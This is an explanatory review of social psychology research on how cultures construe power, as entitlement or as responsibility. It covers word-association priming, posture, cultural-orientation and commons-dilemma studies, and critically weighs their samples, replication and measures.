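# Power as responsibility and power as entitlement: cultural differences in what power is for

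## What power means, and why its meaning might matter

Social psychologists usually define power as asymmetric control over outcomes or resources that other people value. A manager who decides whether a subordinate keeps a job has power in this sense, because the subordinate needs the wage more than the manager needs that particular subordinate. People with such power differ in what they think it is for. One manager sees the freedom to build the team she wants, drop whoever slows it down and try out her own ideas. Another, with the same contract and staff, sees a duty to decide well, because somebody's rent depends on the decision and nobody else can make it. Since the 2000s, psychologists have reported that culture affects which of these views comes to mind first. If they are right, and if these views change how people act, culture may influence who abuses power.

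### Power, status and construal

Power is easy to confuse with status, the respect and admiration a person receives from others. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, distinguishes the two using imaginary team members, Pat and Sandy. Pat has everyone's respect and tells Sandy to do something Sandy doesn't want to do. If Sandy wants Pat's approval, or the approval of teammates who side with Pat, then Pat controls something Sandy values and so has power. If Sandy doesn't care what any of them think, Pat has status but not power.

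The difference between power and status can matter a good deal for how people behave. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) includes a study of 150 people in which those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous sharing game, while those who felt they had more status gave away less. This is a single, fairly small correlational result, but a researcher who lumped power and status together might have seen no effect.

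A person's construal of power is what they take power to mean or to be for, as distinct from how much power they have or feel they have. *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank manager who invests clients' money. She may think mostly about her freedom to choose investments, or mostly about the retirement funds that only she can look after. Her control over the money is the same either way. In the paper's experiments, people who took one view felt no more powerful than people who took the other.

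### The standard account of what power does

Most researchers have studied how much power people have rather than what power means. The best-known theory is the approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. They argued that powerful people have many rewards available and meet little interference, so they look for opportunities and go after rewards ("approach"), feel good, and pursue their own goals without much restraint. People without power face threats and punishment, so they watch for danger and hold back ("inhibition").

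In *From Power to Action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) had some participants think about having power and then exposed them to an annoying fan. These participants were more likely than others to do something about the fan.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, pooled results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and supported the theory. Power was linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account of the work published by his own university's W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever tendencies are already there. Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to take risks, act aggressively and sexually harass people.

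If power strengthens what is already there, we still need to explain what is there. The evidence on helping is mixed. Sabey's review links power to more of it, but Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, found no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour. They pooled 106 effects from experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power, with 14,871 participants. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, found a correlation of about −0.07 between power and behaviour such as helping and altruism, just short of statistical significance. How much power someone has seems to tell us very little about whether they will help others.

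Scholl and colleagues think that how people construe power can fill the gap. They suggest that people in Western countries see power as an opportunity by default. Two decades of experiments may therefore have measured what power does to people who already see it as freedom.

This is hard to rule out because of who has been studied. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, criticize the field for relying overwhelmingly on brief laboratory tasks with Western undergraduates. Gobel and Miyamoto (2023), in *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank*, point out that most comparisons of Western and East Asian psychology also used college students, which leaves open how people higher or lower in each society's hierarchy think and behave.

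The complaint about Western students is less true than it used to be. Of the 154 papers that Wei and Jiao pooled, 63 were in Chinese. They found that the link between feeling powerful and approach behaviour was stronger in countries with high "power distance", where people more readily accept that power is unequal (China scores 80 on the index they used, the United States 40). That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that hierarchical societies restrain the powerful. But the stronger link doesn't necessarily mean more abuse, because they counted speaking up and innovation as approach behaviour, along with dishonesty and aggression. Zhu and colleagues found that cultural background made no significant difference to the effect of temporary power on prosocial behaviour. Cultural background is a crude measure of what a person takes power to mean, but the result is still some evidence against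 a large effect of culture.

### Wanting power for oneself or for others

The idea that power can serve different ends is older than the research on construal. From the 1970s, the psychologists David McClelland and David Winter studied why people want power. They distinguished a personalized motive, wanting power for one's own standing, from a socialized one, wanting it to benefit others.

McClelland and Burnham (1976), in *Power Is the Great Motivator*, looked for these motives in managers from large American companies. They asked the managers to write stories about work, then scored the stories for a wish to influence people and for signs of self-control, which they called inhibition. When writers scored high on both, the heroes of their stories tended to use power on somebody else's behalf. In an earlier study, people with a strong wish for power and little inhibition were more likely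 to be rude, drink too much, try to exploit others sexually, and collect fancy cars and big offices. In the company that McClelland and Burnham describe most fully, managers with the socialized pattern had the staff with the highest morale.

Morale isn't the same as fair treatment, and one of McClelland and Burnham's own cases shows how much a manager's conduct can differ from his motives. A sales manager they call George Prentice fit the socialized pattern, since he cared more about the institution's growth than about his own power. Yet his colleagues regarded him as a monster because he gave orders and threatened people with dire consequences if they didn't follow them. After a workshop confronted him with this, he began to act more like a coach. McClelland and Burnham thought the change came easily partly because he was already thinking about helping others. That may be right, but thinking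 about helping others hadn't stopped him from making threats.

A motive for seeking power also differs from a construal of it. McClelland and Winter studied why people seek power, while Scholl and colleagues study how people understand it once they have it. Someone may seek a promotion for the salary and then, once she has it, feel responsible for the livelihoods of eleven people.

### Individualism, collectivism and rank

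Individualist cultures emphasize the independent person, while collectivist cultures emphasize ties and duties within a group. Gobel and Miyamoto describe the United States as stressing individual freedom and each person's unique inner qualities, and East Asian societies with a Confucian influence as stressing mutual obligations within hierarchies. They warn that these are rough approximations, and that culture varies a lot by class, region and religion within any country.

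It would be natural to guess that individualists see power as freedom and collectivists see it as duty. The trouble with this guess is that it leaves out rank. Psychologists call an outlook vertical if it accepts rank and competition for rank, and horizontal if it prefers equality. Either can go with individualism or with collectivism, so there are four combinations:

- Vertical individualism: a sales agent wants to finish first in the monthly ranking and wants everybody to see it.
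- Horizontal individualism: a self-employed carpenter wants to work in her own way and has no interest in standing above or below other carpenters.
- Vertical collectivism: an eldest son gives up a job abroad because his father tells him that the family shop needs him.
- Horizontal collectivism: a member of a farming cooperative puts the common harvest before his own plot, but would resent having a boss.

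The agent and the carpenter are both individualists, but only the agent places much value on power as a prize. The son and the farmer both put the group first, but the son lives under someone who gives orders and expects obedience. A collectivist upbringing might teach powerful people to care for those below them, to command them, or both.

### Four contrasts that researchers use

Researchers have described the meaning of power with four pairs of terms. The pairs answer different questions, although they sound similar enough to be mistaken for a single distinction.

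| Contrast | Question | How the manager might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement or responsibility | What does the word "power" bring to mind? | Something I deserve, or a duty |
| Personalized or socialized | Whose benefit is power for? | My own standing, or the team's |
| Opportunity or responsibility | What does my position allow or require? | I can make things happen, or I must take care of things |
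| Achieved or entrusted | Where did my power come from? | I earned it, or others gave it to me |

*Entrusted power enhances psychological other-orientation and altruistic behavioural tendencies* (Gobel, Choi and Uchida, 2025) introduced the contrast between achieved and entrusted power. The contrast concerns where power comes from rather than what it is for, and beliefs about the first can differ from what one might expect given beliefs about the second. A founder may believe that she built her company entirely by her own merit and still worry about her employees' pensions, while an heir may see the family firm as handed down by his ancestors and run it for his own amusement.

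The distinction between opportunity and responsibility is also different from the one between selfishness and generosity, because Scholl and colleagues explicitly leave a person's goals out of their definition. A manager who sees her position as an opportunity may use her freedom to win things for the team, while one who sees it as a responsibility may hoard resources because he thinks he has to look strong in front of other managers.

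In the word-association research that Scholl and colleagues describe, "earn" counts as a word for entitlement, but people also use it to talk about achieved power. Somebody who connects power with earning may believe that bosses can do as they please, or only that bosses get promoted on merit.

The two sides of a pair can also go together. In unpublished data from about 145 German undergraduates, Scholl and colleagues found that individualist values correlated with seeing more opportunity in a powerful role (0.31) but had almost no relation to seeing responsibility. Collectivist values correlated with seeing both more responsibility (0.28) and more opportunity (0.24). If the researchers had made students choose between the two, they would have missed the link between collectivist values and opportunity.

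### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" appears in two of the four pairs, and the word is itself ambiguous. It can mean care for others, which is close to Tost's idea of a felt obligation to act in ways that benefit other people. It can also mean a task that one must do, or being answerable for results, so that somebody can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

Suppose head office tells the manager to cut her payroll by a fifth. If she feels a strong duty to the task, she'll make the cuts carefully and on time, whatever she feels about the people who lose their jobs. If she cares about her staff, she may argue against the cuts or delay them. She is also answerable to head office for the payroll, but not to her staff. These are all kinds of "responsibility", but they give her reasons to act in different ways.

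Scholl and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They define the responsibility construal as a commitment to take care of things, but in much of their research on what produces it, they asked people how responsible they felt for others. So it's unclear whether those studies changed how people saw their power or simply gave them the goal of helping someone. Being answerable is different again, since it depends on the situation as well as on the person's outlook. For example, a manager who feels no duty may still behave well because they expect an audit.

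### Four claims that need different evidence

The argument that culture affects the abuse of power by way of its meaning contains four claims:

1. Cultures differ in what power means to people.
2. The meaning of power changes what powerful people do.
3. The changed conduct is less abusive.
4. Culture explains abuse better than evolved drives do.

One could accept any of the first three claims and reject the next. Researchers can show that meanings differ by giving people in several countries the same questions or timed task and comparing the answers. But what people say about power is poor evidence of what they will do with it. Three studies in *Power shapes power construal* found that people in a powerful condition tended to describe power in socialized terms, and that a sense of entitlement helped explain this. A boss who talks a lot about service may mostly feel that he deserves the job.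 To show that meaning changes conduct, researchers have to change what power means to people while holding the amount of power fixed, then observe what they do.

It is harder to show that the new conduct is less abusive, because kindness can also keep people subordinate. Bettache and colleagues describe five studies, with 1,322 participants in total, of how majority groups in Germany and Israel help disadvantaged groups. In Germany, people who felt both threatened by the disadvantaged group and strong social pressure to help it gave more of the kind of help that brings temporary relief but leaves recipients dependent. A dutiful employer could easily do the same. A good test would have to examine what happens to people with less power, including whom the powerful punish and whether anyone can refuse their help.

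Evidence that culture matters doesn't show that it matters more than evolved drives. Comparing the two requires data from many societies, with both measured in the same analysis. We also can't assume that evolution pushes only towards domination. Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, argue from research on primates that subordinates can form alliances against a bad leader, which forces leaders to serve the group's interests. If they're right, a sense of duty in the powerful may be partly evolved too.

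## The word-association experiment with American and East Asian participants

The most direct evidence that power brings different ideas to mind in different cultures comes from a word-association experiment that did not ask participants for their opinions about power. Zhong, Magee and colleagues (2006) used it in their book chapter *Power, Culture, and Action* to support a theory of why powerful people behave differently in the West and in East Asia. Researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that Americans connect power with entitlement, while East Asians connect it with responsibility.

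### How the experiment worked

The experiment relied on a lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a real word. Gobel and Miyamoto describe the steps:

1. The word "power", or the control word "paper", flashes on a screen for 86 milliseconds, supposedly without the participant noticing it.
2. A string of letters appears. It may be a word about entitlement, such as "merit" or "deserve", a word about responsibility, such as "dependable" or "duty", or a non-word.
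3. The participant decides as quickly and accurately as possible whether the string is a word.
4. The researchers compare how long people take over the two kinds of word.

People usually recognize a word faster if they have just seen a related one, so seeing "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse". If seeing "power" speeds up recognition of "deserve" more than it does "duty", the person probably links power more strongly with deserving than with duty. This effect is hard to fake, which is an advantage over a questionnaire, where people can say what a good boss is supposed to say.

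After the word "power", American participants responded faster to entitlement words than to responsibility words. East Asian participants did the opposite. Gobel and Miyamoto conclude that power means focusing on oneself to the Americans and focusing on others to the East Asians.

The control word helps separate the effect of "power" from differences between the words being recognized. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American takes 570 milliseconds to recognize "merit" after "power" and 620 to recognize "dependable". That might only be because "dependable" is longer. But if the same person takes 600 and 625 milliseconds after "paper", then recognition after "power" is 30 milliseconds faster for "merit" and only 5 faster for "dependable", which suggests a link between "power" and "merit". Gobel and Miyamoto report which words people recognized faster after "power", but not how those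 times compared with the times after "paper".

Word length alone couldn't explain why the two groups showed opposite patterns, but familiarity with the words could if the East Asian participants were reading in a second language. Gobel and Miyamoto don't say which language the task used. They also don't give sample sizes or effect sizes, so the difference in response times could be small or based on few people.

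### The theory: action in the West, restraint in East Asia

Zhong and colleagues wanted to qualify the earlier finding that power makes people act. Besides the study with the annoying fan, Galinsky and colleagues had found that people with power in a group task were more likely to take another card in simulated blackjack. In a third experiment, thinking about power made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, a situation where private and group interests conflict.

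Zhong and colleagues attribute this to what power means in the West. They argue that Westerners, who tend to see themselves as independent, understand power as influence and entitlement, and use it assertively to satisfy themselves. East Asians, who tend to see themselves as interdependent, understand it as responsibility, consider how their behaviour will affect others, and therefore hold back.

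The theory allows for exceptions, depending on the type of action and which groups it affects. If powerful people hold back because they worry about the consequences for others, they should have less reason to hold back when the action helps the people they feel responsible for. A Korean manager might hesitate to close a branch office but act at once to get medical help for a subordinate's child.

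But even if the theory is right that power makes East Asians more restrained, they might not treat people better. In the social dilemma that Galinsky and colleagues used, power led people to act whether the action helped others or hurt them, so someone who becomes more restrained might do less of both. Holding back can also mean leaving a bullied employee without help. The prediction of restraint is itself uncertain, because in *Status Decreases Dominance in the West but Increases Dominance in the East*, high status made Chinese and Indian participants punish others more.

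### How far to trust the result

No journal article seems to report the word-association experiment in full, and no replication seems to have been published. A later review dates the experiment to 2005 but cites as its source the 2006 chapter, whose abstract presents a theory and mentions no experiment. Gobel and Miyamoto, writing seventeen years after the chapter appeared, still cite only the chapter. In *Stand tall, but don't put your feet up*, Park, Streamer and colleagues (2013) cite the chapter for its ideas about how cultures see power, not for data, although Adam Galinsky worked on both the paper and the chapter.

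This makes the result hard for anyone outside the team to check, though it does not show that the result is false. Reviews that cite the result are all relying on the same experiment.

The method has a mixed record too. In priming research, psychologists expose people to a word or idea and look for effects on what they think or do next, and some famous findings have failed to replicate. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly after working with words related to old age. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walking with infrared sensors and found the effect only when the experimenters expected it. Replication has also been a problem in research on power, where many experiments make people feel powerful by asking them to remember a time when they had power. Lammers and colleagues acknowledge failures to replicate the effects of this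 task, and suggest that its effects depend on how easily people can recall such a time.

Those failures are only partly relevant to Zhong and colleagues' experiment. The claim that one word can speed up the recognition of a related word a moment later is much smaller than the claim that a few words can change how somebody walks down a corridor. Psychologists have found the word-recognition effect many times when people can see the first word. When they can't, the effect is usually smaller and depends more on the details of the display. Some people may be able to read a word shown for 86 milliseconds, unless it appears away from where they are looking or something covers it straight afterwards. If participants did see "power", the link could still be real, but there would be less reason to call it automatic.

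The sample size is a more serious worry. To support the cultural claim, the researchers needed to show that an already small effect ran in opposite directions in two groups, which takes far more participants than showing that the effect exists. Without that many participants, the experiment is best treated as a plausible lead.

A later study gives the idea some indirect support but also complicates it. *My general manager is warmer than department manager* examined the traits that people infer from someone's behaviour without meaning to. Chinese participants more readily inferred warm traits, such as kindness, when a senior manager behaved well, and cold traits when a junior manager behaved badly. Americans more readily inferred cold traits whichever kind of manager they read about. The Chinese participants' expectation that senior managers would be socially responsible helped explain their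 inferences, but the same expectation did not help explain the Americans'. There does seem to be a cultural difference in what people expect from the powerful. But the junior managers had power too, so the Chinese participants' expectation of responsibility was tied more to seniority than to power itself.

### Feeling responsible for a layoff

A difference in association would matter more if people also differed in how responsible they feel for what they do. William Maddux, who also co-wrote the 2006 chapter, and Masaki Yuki studied a closely related question in *The "Ripple Effect"* (2006). They proposed that East Asians pay more attention than Westerners to the distant consequences of an event.

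In the study most relevant to power, 87 American and 70 Japanese students imagined being the president of a large company in financial trouble. The president dismisses 15% of the staff and cuts everyone else's salary by 15%, including his or her own. The students estimated how many people this would affect, then rated how responsible they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5.

On average, the Japanese students thought that about 4,500 people would be affected, while the Americans thought about 1,400 would be. The Japanese students felt more responsible than the Americans did to the dismissed employees and their families, and for a rise in local crime a year later. The Americans felt more responsible for cutting their own salary, and the groups didn't differ over the employees who took pay cuts. The differences were modest, with nationality accounting for about 6% of the variation in answers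 about the families, 4% for the dismissed employees and 3% for the crime.

Gobel and Miyamoto cite this study to show that Japanese leaders have internalized the expectation that they will take responsibility. But the participants were students who imagined being leaders, and some of them may have been describing what they thought a company president ought to feel.

The study also can't show whether feeling responsible changes what people do, because every student read that they had already decided on the dismissals and so couldn't choose to dismiss fewer people or save money another way. Maddux and Yuki suggest that concern about distant consequences may partly explain Japan's tradition of lifetime employment. That's possible, but a company can also keep its workers because of labour law, union pressure or the cost of training new ones.

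Maddux and Yuki's other studies raise a different problem, which is that the effect may have little to do with power:

- **A shot in a game of pool.** 22 Asian American and 18 European American students judged how much one shot would affect later play. The Asian Americans saw a larger effect on the sixth shot and on the outcome of the game, while the European Americans saw a larger effect on the very next shot.
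- **A new national park.** 43 Japanese and 35 American students listed the consequences of turning an area into a park. Indirect consequences made up 54% of the Japanese answers and 38% of the American ones.
- **A car accident.** 102 Japanese and 122 American students imagined hitting the car in front on the way to a student government meeting. The Japanese felt more responsible for delaying other commuters and for a second accident further back. The Americans felt more responsible for the damage to both cars.

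Nobody has power over anybody in the pool game or the park. If the same pattern appears there, the students who imagined being company presidents may have traced consequences further out of general habit, regardless of what they thought power meant. Maddux and Yuki note that different expectations of leaders may have contributed to the results for the layoff and the accident, and that their studies can't separate the two explanations.

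The responses to the accident also show why it's misleading to say that East Asians simply feel more responsible. The Americans were more likely to say they would apologize to the driver they had hit (4.60 against 3.97 on a five-point scale), while the Japanese were more likely to say they would apologize to the commuters stuck in traffic (2.65 against 2.28). This matters for abuse, which often has a direct victim, because wider concern doesn't always mean more concern for the person directly harmed. A boss who worries about the whole firm, its customers and its reputation might feel worse about a scandal than about the employee he humiliated. The layoff study gives some reason to doubt this, since the Japanese students did feel more responsible to the people they had dismissed.

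### Feet on the desk

Before Park and colleagues' study, research had suggested that open, expansive postures make people feel powerful. Some psychologists thought this effect was universal because other animals also make themselves look big. Park and colleagues thought the effect would depend on whether the posture fit a culture's norms.

The researchers first asked 80 students, about half of them born in East Asia, to rate photographs of a man in different postures for traits such as modesty and restraint. Both groups thought that leaning back with his feet on the desk fit these traits worst. They then had other students hold a posture for three minutes.

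| Expansive posture | Participants | Effect on how powerful people felt, compared with a closed posture |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with hands spread on the desk | 213 | Increased, with no significant cultural difference |
| Sitting upright with limbs spread | 119 | Increased, with no significant cultural difference |
| Leaning back with feet on the desk | 106 | Increased for Americans only |

Americans rated their power at 7.48 on an 11-point scale with their feet on the desk and 6.73 in a closed posture. East Asians rated theirs at 6.17 and 6.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Americans also completed more word fragments with words about power when their feet were on the desk, for example by turning "l_ad" into "lead" rather than "load". Posture made no significant difference to the words East Asians formed.

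Two of the three expansive postures went with a sense of power among both Americans and East Asians. The groups differed in their reaction to the third, which both considered immodest. Gobel and Miyamoto therefore summarize this research too broadly when they say that expansive postures go with a sense of power among Americans but not among East Asians.

In a final study, 83 students held either the feet-on-desk posture or a closed one and then made three imaginary choices, such as whether to leave the site of a plane crash to look for help. The Americans chose the bolder option more often with their feet on the desk than in the closed posture (on average 2.36 times out of three, against 1.75), but the East Asians did not (1.79 against 1.94).

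This result doesn't test the theory that power leads to restraint in East Asia. The feet-on-desk posture hadn't made East Asians feel powerful, so there is no reason to expect it to change how they act. A proper test would have used a posture that did make them feel powerful, such as spreading their hands on the desk, and then checked whether they became bolder or more cautious.

The results also call for caution because the cultural differences in felt power, word completion and bold choices had p-values of 0.036, 0.048 and 0.043, all just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the effects were large, we would expect at least one of these values to be much lower. However, the East Asian participants were all attending college in the United States and had moved there in their mid-teens on average, so the studies may understate the difference between people who live in the two regions.

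### From association to conduct

If a large replication confirmed that "power" speeds up responses to "duty" for East Asians and "deserve" for Americans, it would show which ideas people have learned to associate, but not whether they approve of the association. An American who has worked for several greedy bosses may link power with entitlement because she resents it, and run her own team quite differently.

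It is also unclear whose duty people have in mind when they associate "power" with "duty". In a hierarchical society, they may connect the two because those below owe obedience to those above. A son who hears "duty" whenever his father gives an order could recognize the word very quickly after "power" without ever having learned that fathers owe anything to sons. The task would record the same fast response for someone who thinks that the powerful must look after the weak, although the two could behave very differently once they were in charge.

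Nationality is also only a rough guide to what a person associates with power. Carlos Torelli and Sharon Shavitt partly avoided this problem by measuring individuals' cultural orientation. A follow-up to the layoff study could measure each student's associations and then let them decide how many people to dismiss. It might show whether a president who links power with duty dismisses fewer people or only feels worse about dismissing them.

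## Power for status or for helping others: the studies of cultural orientation

To look beyond nationality, Torelli and Shavitt (2010), in *Culture and Concepts of Power*, measured individuals' cultural orientations as well as comparing groups. Across five studies, people who scored high on vertical individualism tended to think of power in personalized terms, as a way to gain status and prestige, while those who scored high on horizontal collectivism tended to think of it in socialized terms, as a way to help others.

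### How researchers measure cultural orientation

The usual method is a questionnaire. Harry Triandis and Michele Gelfand published a widely used version in 1998, with 16 statements that people rate on a nine-point scale. Four statements measure each orientation, along these lines:

| Orientation | What high scorers agree with |
|---|---|
| Vertical individualism | Winning matters a great deal, and I want to do my job better than others do |
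| Horizontal individualism | I rely on myself and do things my own way |
| Vertical collectivism | I should make sacrifices for my family and respect my group's decisions |
| Horizontal collectivism | My co-workers' well-being matters to me, and I like cooperating |

The questionnaire gives each person four scores rather than sorting people into four types. A nurse who wants to be the best on her ward and also cares about the other nurses could score high on both vertical individualism and horizontal collectivism. In *Power and Loneliness*, a study of 733 people with an average age of 22, the correlation between those two scores was only 0.04, so you could hardly predict one from the other. Torelli and Shavitt's two meanings of power could therefore easily coexist in one person.

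These scores may predict what people think power is for simply because the two sets of questions are similar. Someone who says that her co-workers' well-being matters to her has already suggested how she would want to treat them as their boss, so she may just be repeating herself if she then says that power is for helping others. The same is true of someone who says he wants to win and then says that power is for getting ahead. The evidence is more interesting the further it gets from opinions that resemble the questionnaire.

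### Beliefs, memories, brands and the use of power

Torelli and Shavitt found that cultural orientation predicted beliefs about the appropriate uses of power. This is their least surprising result, since it relates one set of stated opinions to another.

Orientation also predicted people's memories of power. This is harder to attribute to mere repetition, because people had to recall an event from their own lives. For example, when asked about a time they had power, one former team captain might remember beating a rival to the captaincy, while another might remember persuading the coach to keep a struggling player. The two may have behaved differently, or they may have done much the same things and remembered different parts. Either would suggest that power means something different to each of them, but only the first would mean that they used it differently.

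Torelli and Shavitt, who study marketing, drew a third kind of evidence from attitudes, including attitudes to brands. According to *Consumer sentiment shaped by differing cultural attitudes toward power*, from the University of Illinois, people high in vertical individualism liked brands that stood for status and prestige, while people high in horizontal collectivism liked brands that stood for concern about others' welfare. This is fairly weak evidence about power, because somebody can like a company that gives to charity without having any view about what bosses owe their staff.

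Torelli and Shavitt also found that culture predicted when and how people used power, and how they defended it. The last finding is the most relevant to abuse of power. If a manager sees power as personal standing, a subordinate who corrects him in a meeting threatens what he wants power for. A manager who sees power as a way to help others might take the correction more calmly, but she could become just as fierce if someone threatened her team. So a socialized view of power may affect what people defend more than how fiercely they defend it.

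### Why this isn't a contrast between West and East

The studies included European Americans, East Asians, Hispanic immigrants, and students in Brazil and Norway. The Brazilians scored highest on horizontal collectivism, and they liked the brands with a social purpose better. The Norwegians were among the lowest on vertical individualism and liked the status brands less than any other group did.

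Norway doesn't fit the idea that Westerners see power as a personal prize. Shavitt describes Scandinavians as very individualistic, but also as modest and concerned with equal outcomes. If individualism alone made people value power for status, Norwegians should have liked the status brands about as much as Americans did. Brazil doesn't fit the idea that seeing power as a responsibility depends on a Confucian tradition of duty, because its students were the strongest horizontal collectivists without having that tradition.

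These comparisons of groups are also limited, because they include so few groups. Brazil and Norway differ in wealth, religion, language, inequality and much else, and any of these could affect which brands students like. The comparisons of individuals include many more people, but a pattern among individuals needn't hold between countries. Within every country, the people who care most about their co-workers might be the most likely to say that power is for helping, but the country with the most caring people on average might still have the most selfish officials. Torelli and Shavitt found the pattern at both levels, which is stronger evidence than finding it at only one.

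They did not link either meaning of power to the other two orientations. This research began with Torelli's (2007) dissertation, *Culture and Mental Representations of Power*, which distinguishes cultures that link power with status, cultures that link it with other people's welfare, and cultures that give power little importance. Horizontal individualism seems to belong in the third group. A self-employed carpenter who wants neither a boss nor an apprentice may have no particular idea of what power is for, because she rarely thinks about it.

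Vertical collectivism is the bigger gap. An eldest son who runs the family shop may believe both that he owes his relatives a living and that they owe him obedience, so the contrast between personalized and socialized power describes him badly.

This also means that the studies don't confirm what Zhong and colleagues proposed about East Asia. Their proposal described a sense of responsibility among people who live in hierarchies, but in Torelli and Shavitt's studies, the socialized view of power was associated with a preference for equality. A later article from the University of Illinois describes horizontal collectivists as people who don't automatically submit to authority.

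When the 2010 paper came out, Shavitt illustrated the contrast with two famous men. She thought Donald Trump, then a businessman, could symbolize power that people openly use for themselves. Hugo Chávez, then Venezuela's president, was her example of a leader many people idealize as a protector of the helpless. But she also said that leaders like Chávez "drape themselves in collectivism". A leader can do that without sharing his followers' belief that power is for helping people, and ambitious people have a reason to sound benevolent where that belief is common.

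Shavitt also guessed that Trump would be less popular in North Dakota than in Manhattan. Trump went on to win North Dakota easily in three presidential elections and to lose Manhattan heavily each time. Votes depend on much besides what people think power is for, so these results don't count against the studies themselves. They do suggest that it's hard to predict from general impressions of a region which powerful people its residents will admire.

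### Reminders of power and memory for products

Torelli and Shavitt next asked whether these meanings affect how people take in information. *The impact of power on information processing depends on cultural orientation* (2011) reports two studies based on the idea that someone who wants to rise above other people can rely on stereotypes of them, while someone who wants to help needs to learn what each person is like.

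The researchers tested this by giving people information about a product, some of which fit what they already expected and some of which didn't. Suppose you expect a cheap camera to be flimsy, and then read that it has a plastic case, which fits, and that it survived a fall down a staircase, which doesn't. If you later recognize the plastic case better than the fall, you have processed the information in a stereotyped way. If you recognize the fall better, you have paid attention to what makes this camera unusual, which psychologists call individuating.

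When researchers prompted people to think about personalized power, those high in vertical individualism were better at recognizing information that fit their expectations than information that didn't. People high in horizontal collectivism remembered the unexpected information better when they were prompted to think about socialized power.

It would be a stretch to conclude from this that one group stereotyped other people and the other treated them as individuals, because the test involved cameras rather than people under the participants' power. The same habits of attention might well carry over to judging employees, but a manager who notices everything unusual about a subordinate can use that knowledge to help him or to find his weaknesses.

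A reminder that power can help others might make people attend to details because it makes them think about helping, whatever they would otherwise think about power. A better test of whether culture supplies the meaning of power would be whether the same neutral reminder of power pushes the two groups in opposite directions. Torelli's dissertation comes closer to this test. Across three studies, bringing power to mind led people high in vertical individualism to stereotype more than people low in it, and people high in horizontal collectivism to individuate more than people low in it.

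*Power boosts reliance on preferred processing styles* offers a rival explanation that does not involve culture. In three studies, power made people who already preferred quick rules of thumb rely more on stereotypes, and made people who preferred to work through information systematically rely on them less. People in the control and powerless conditions showed neither effect. Perhaps vertical individualists tend to like mental shortcuts and horizontal collectivists tend to like details, in which case power would only have strengthened each group's habits. That would fit Sabey's comparison of power to caffeine. Both explanations may be partly right, and a study that measured cultural orientation and thinking style in the same people could help separate them.

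### Managers who share a fishing ground

Kopelman (2009), in *The effect of culture and power on cooperation in commons dilemmas*, studied how much people take from a resource that others also need. Her participants were full-time managers on executive MBA programmes in Germany, Hong Kong, Israel and the United States.

In the task used in *Cooperation in Multicultural Negotiations* (Kopelman, Hardin and colleagues, 2016), each manager represented an association that fished for sharks off the same coast. The associations were catching sharks faster than the population could recover, so the group needed to cut back, but each association could make more money by catching more. Some managers had high economic power because they represented large commercial fleets, which had a bigger share of the market and depended less on the sharks for their profits. Others represented recreational fishers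 and had low power. The researchers assigned these roles at random, and everyone knew how each association's profits worked.

Kopelman found that Israeli managers were more likely than Germans or Americans to do what was rational for themselves alone, taking more when they had high power than low power. She classed Israel as vertical individualist, so this is roughly what Torelli and Shavitt would predict. Egocentrism, the tendency to think that whatever suits you is fair, seems to explain part of the effect. A manager with a big fleet may sincerely believe that it's fair to take a big catch. Power also interacted with culture among the Hong Kong managers, but Kopelman found that egocentrism didn't explain the effect there.

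Randomly assigning roles strengthens the study because the managers with high power weren't people who had sought it. But nationality can't be randomly assigned, and only one country represented each orientation, so any other difference between Israeli and German managers could have produced the result. Taking too many imaginary sharks is also a mild abuse of power, since the powerful managers couldn't punish or threaten anyone.

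The country labels are also questionable. Kopelman and colleagues class Americans as horizontal individualists because the American managers in their study placed relatively low value on hierarchy, but Shavitt used American culture to illustrate the view that power is legitimately for personal status. Kopelman and colleagues also class Germans as horizontal collectivists, although some people think of collectivism as non-Western. The managers may not represent their countries, as Kopelman and colleagues point out. Even so, if Americans can be vertical in one study and horizontal in another, being American is a poor indicator of either orientation.

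The 2016 paper analysed 181 low-power managers from the same programme of data collection, which ran from 1999 to 2002. The managers first decided privately how much to catch. They then met for half an hour with representatives of the other associations, including a high-power manager from a different culture, and decided again.

On average, these managers cut their planned catch by 15% after talking. Only the managers from Hong Kong, which the researchers class as vertical collectivist, changed their behaviour depending on who held the power. They cut their catch by 40% after meeting a powerful German and by 26% after meeting a powerful American, but raised it by 16% after meeting a powerful Israeli.

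The Hong Kong managers became more competitive when an Israeli was in charge, although people from a hierarchical, group-minded culture might have been expected to defer to whoever held power. Retaliation is a plausible explanation, since low-power managers in general expected Israelis to cooperate less. But across the whole sample, managers' expectations of the powerful person did not correlate with how much they cut their own catch. The exact percentages are also very uncertain, because there were only 50 Hong Kong managers, divided among three kinds of counterpart. Still, the result suggests that a powerful person's culture can affect how other people behave, which a study of the powerful alone would miss.

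### Can the measures separate power from individualism?

Daphna Oyserman raised a more basic problem four years before Torelli and Shavitt's first paper on power. In *The Horizontal/Vertical Distinction in Cross‐Cultural Consumer Research* (2006), Shavitt, Torelli and two colleagues argued that a preference for hierarchy or equality has its own effects, distinct from those of individualism and collectivism. They conceded that some methods mix up the two distinctions. In *High Power, Low Power, and Equality*, Oyserman welcomed the attention to power but thought that their own approach mixed them up too.

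The questionnaire gives one score for accepting hierarchy in an individualist way and another for accepting it in a collectivist way, but none for accepting hierarchy in general. If vertical individualism predicts a belief that power is for status, the cause could therefore be individualism, acceptance of hierarchy, or the combination. Torelli and Shavitt's main comparison makes the cause even harder to identify, because vertical individualists and horizontal collectivists differ in both respects.

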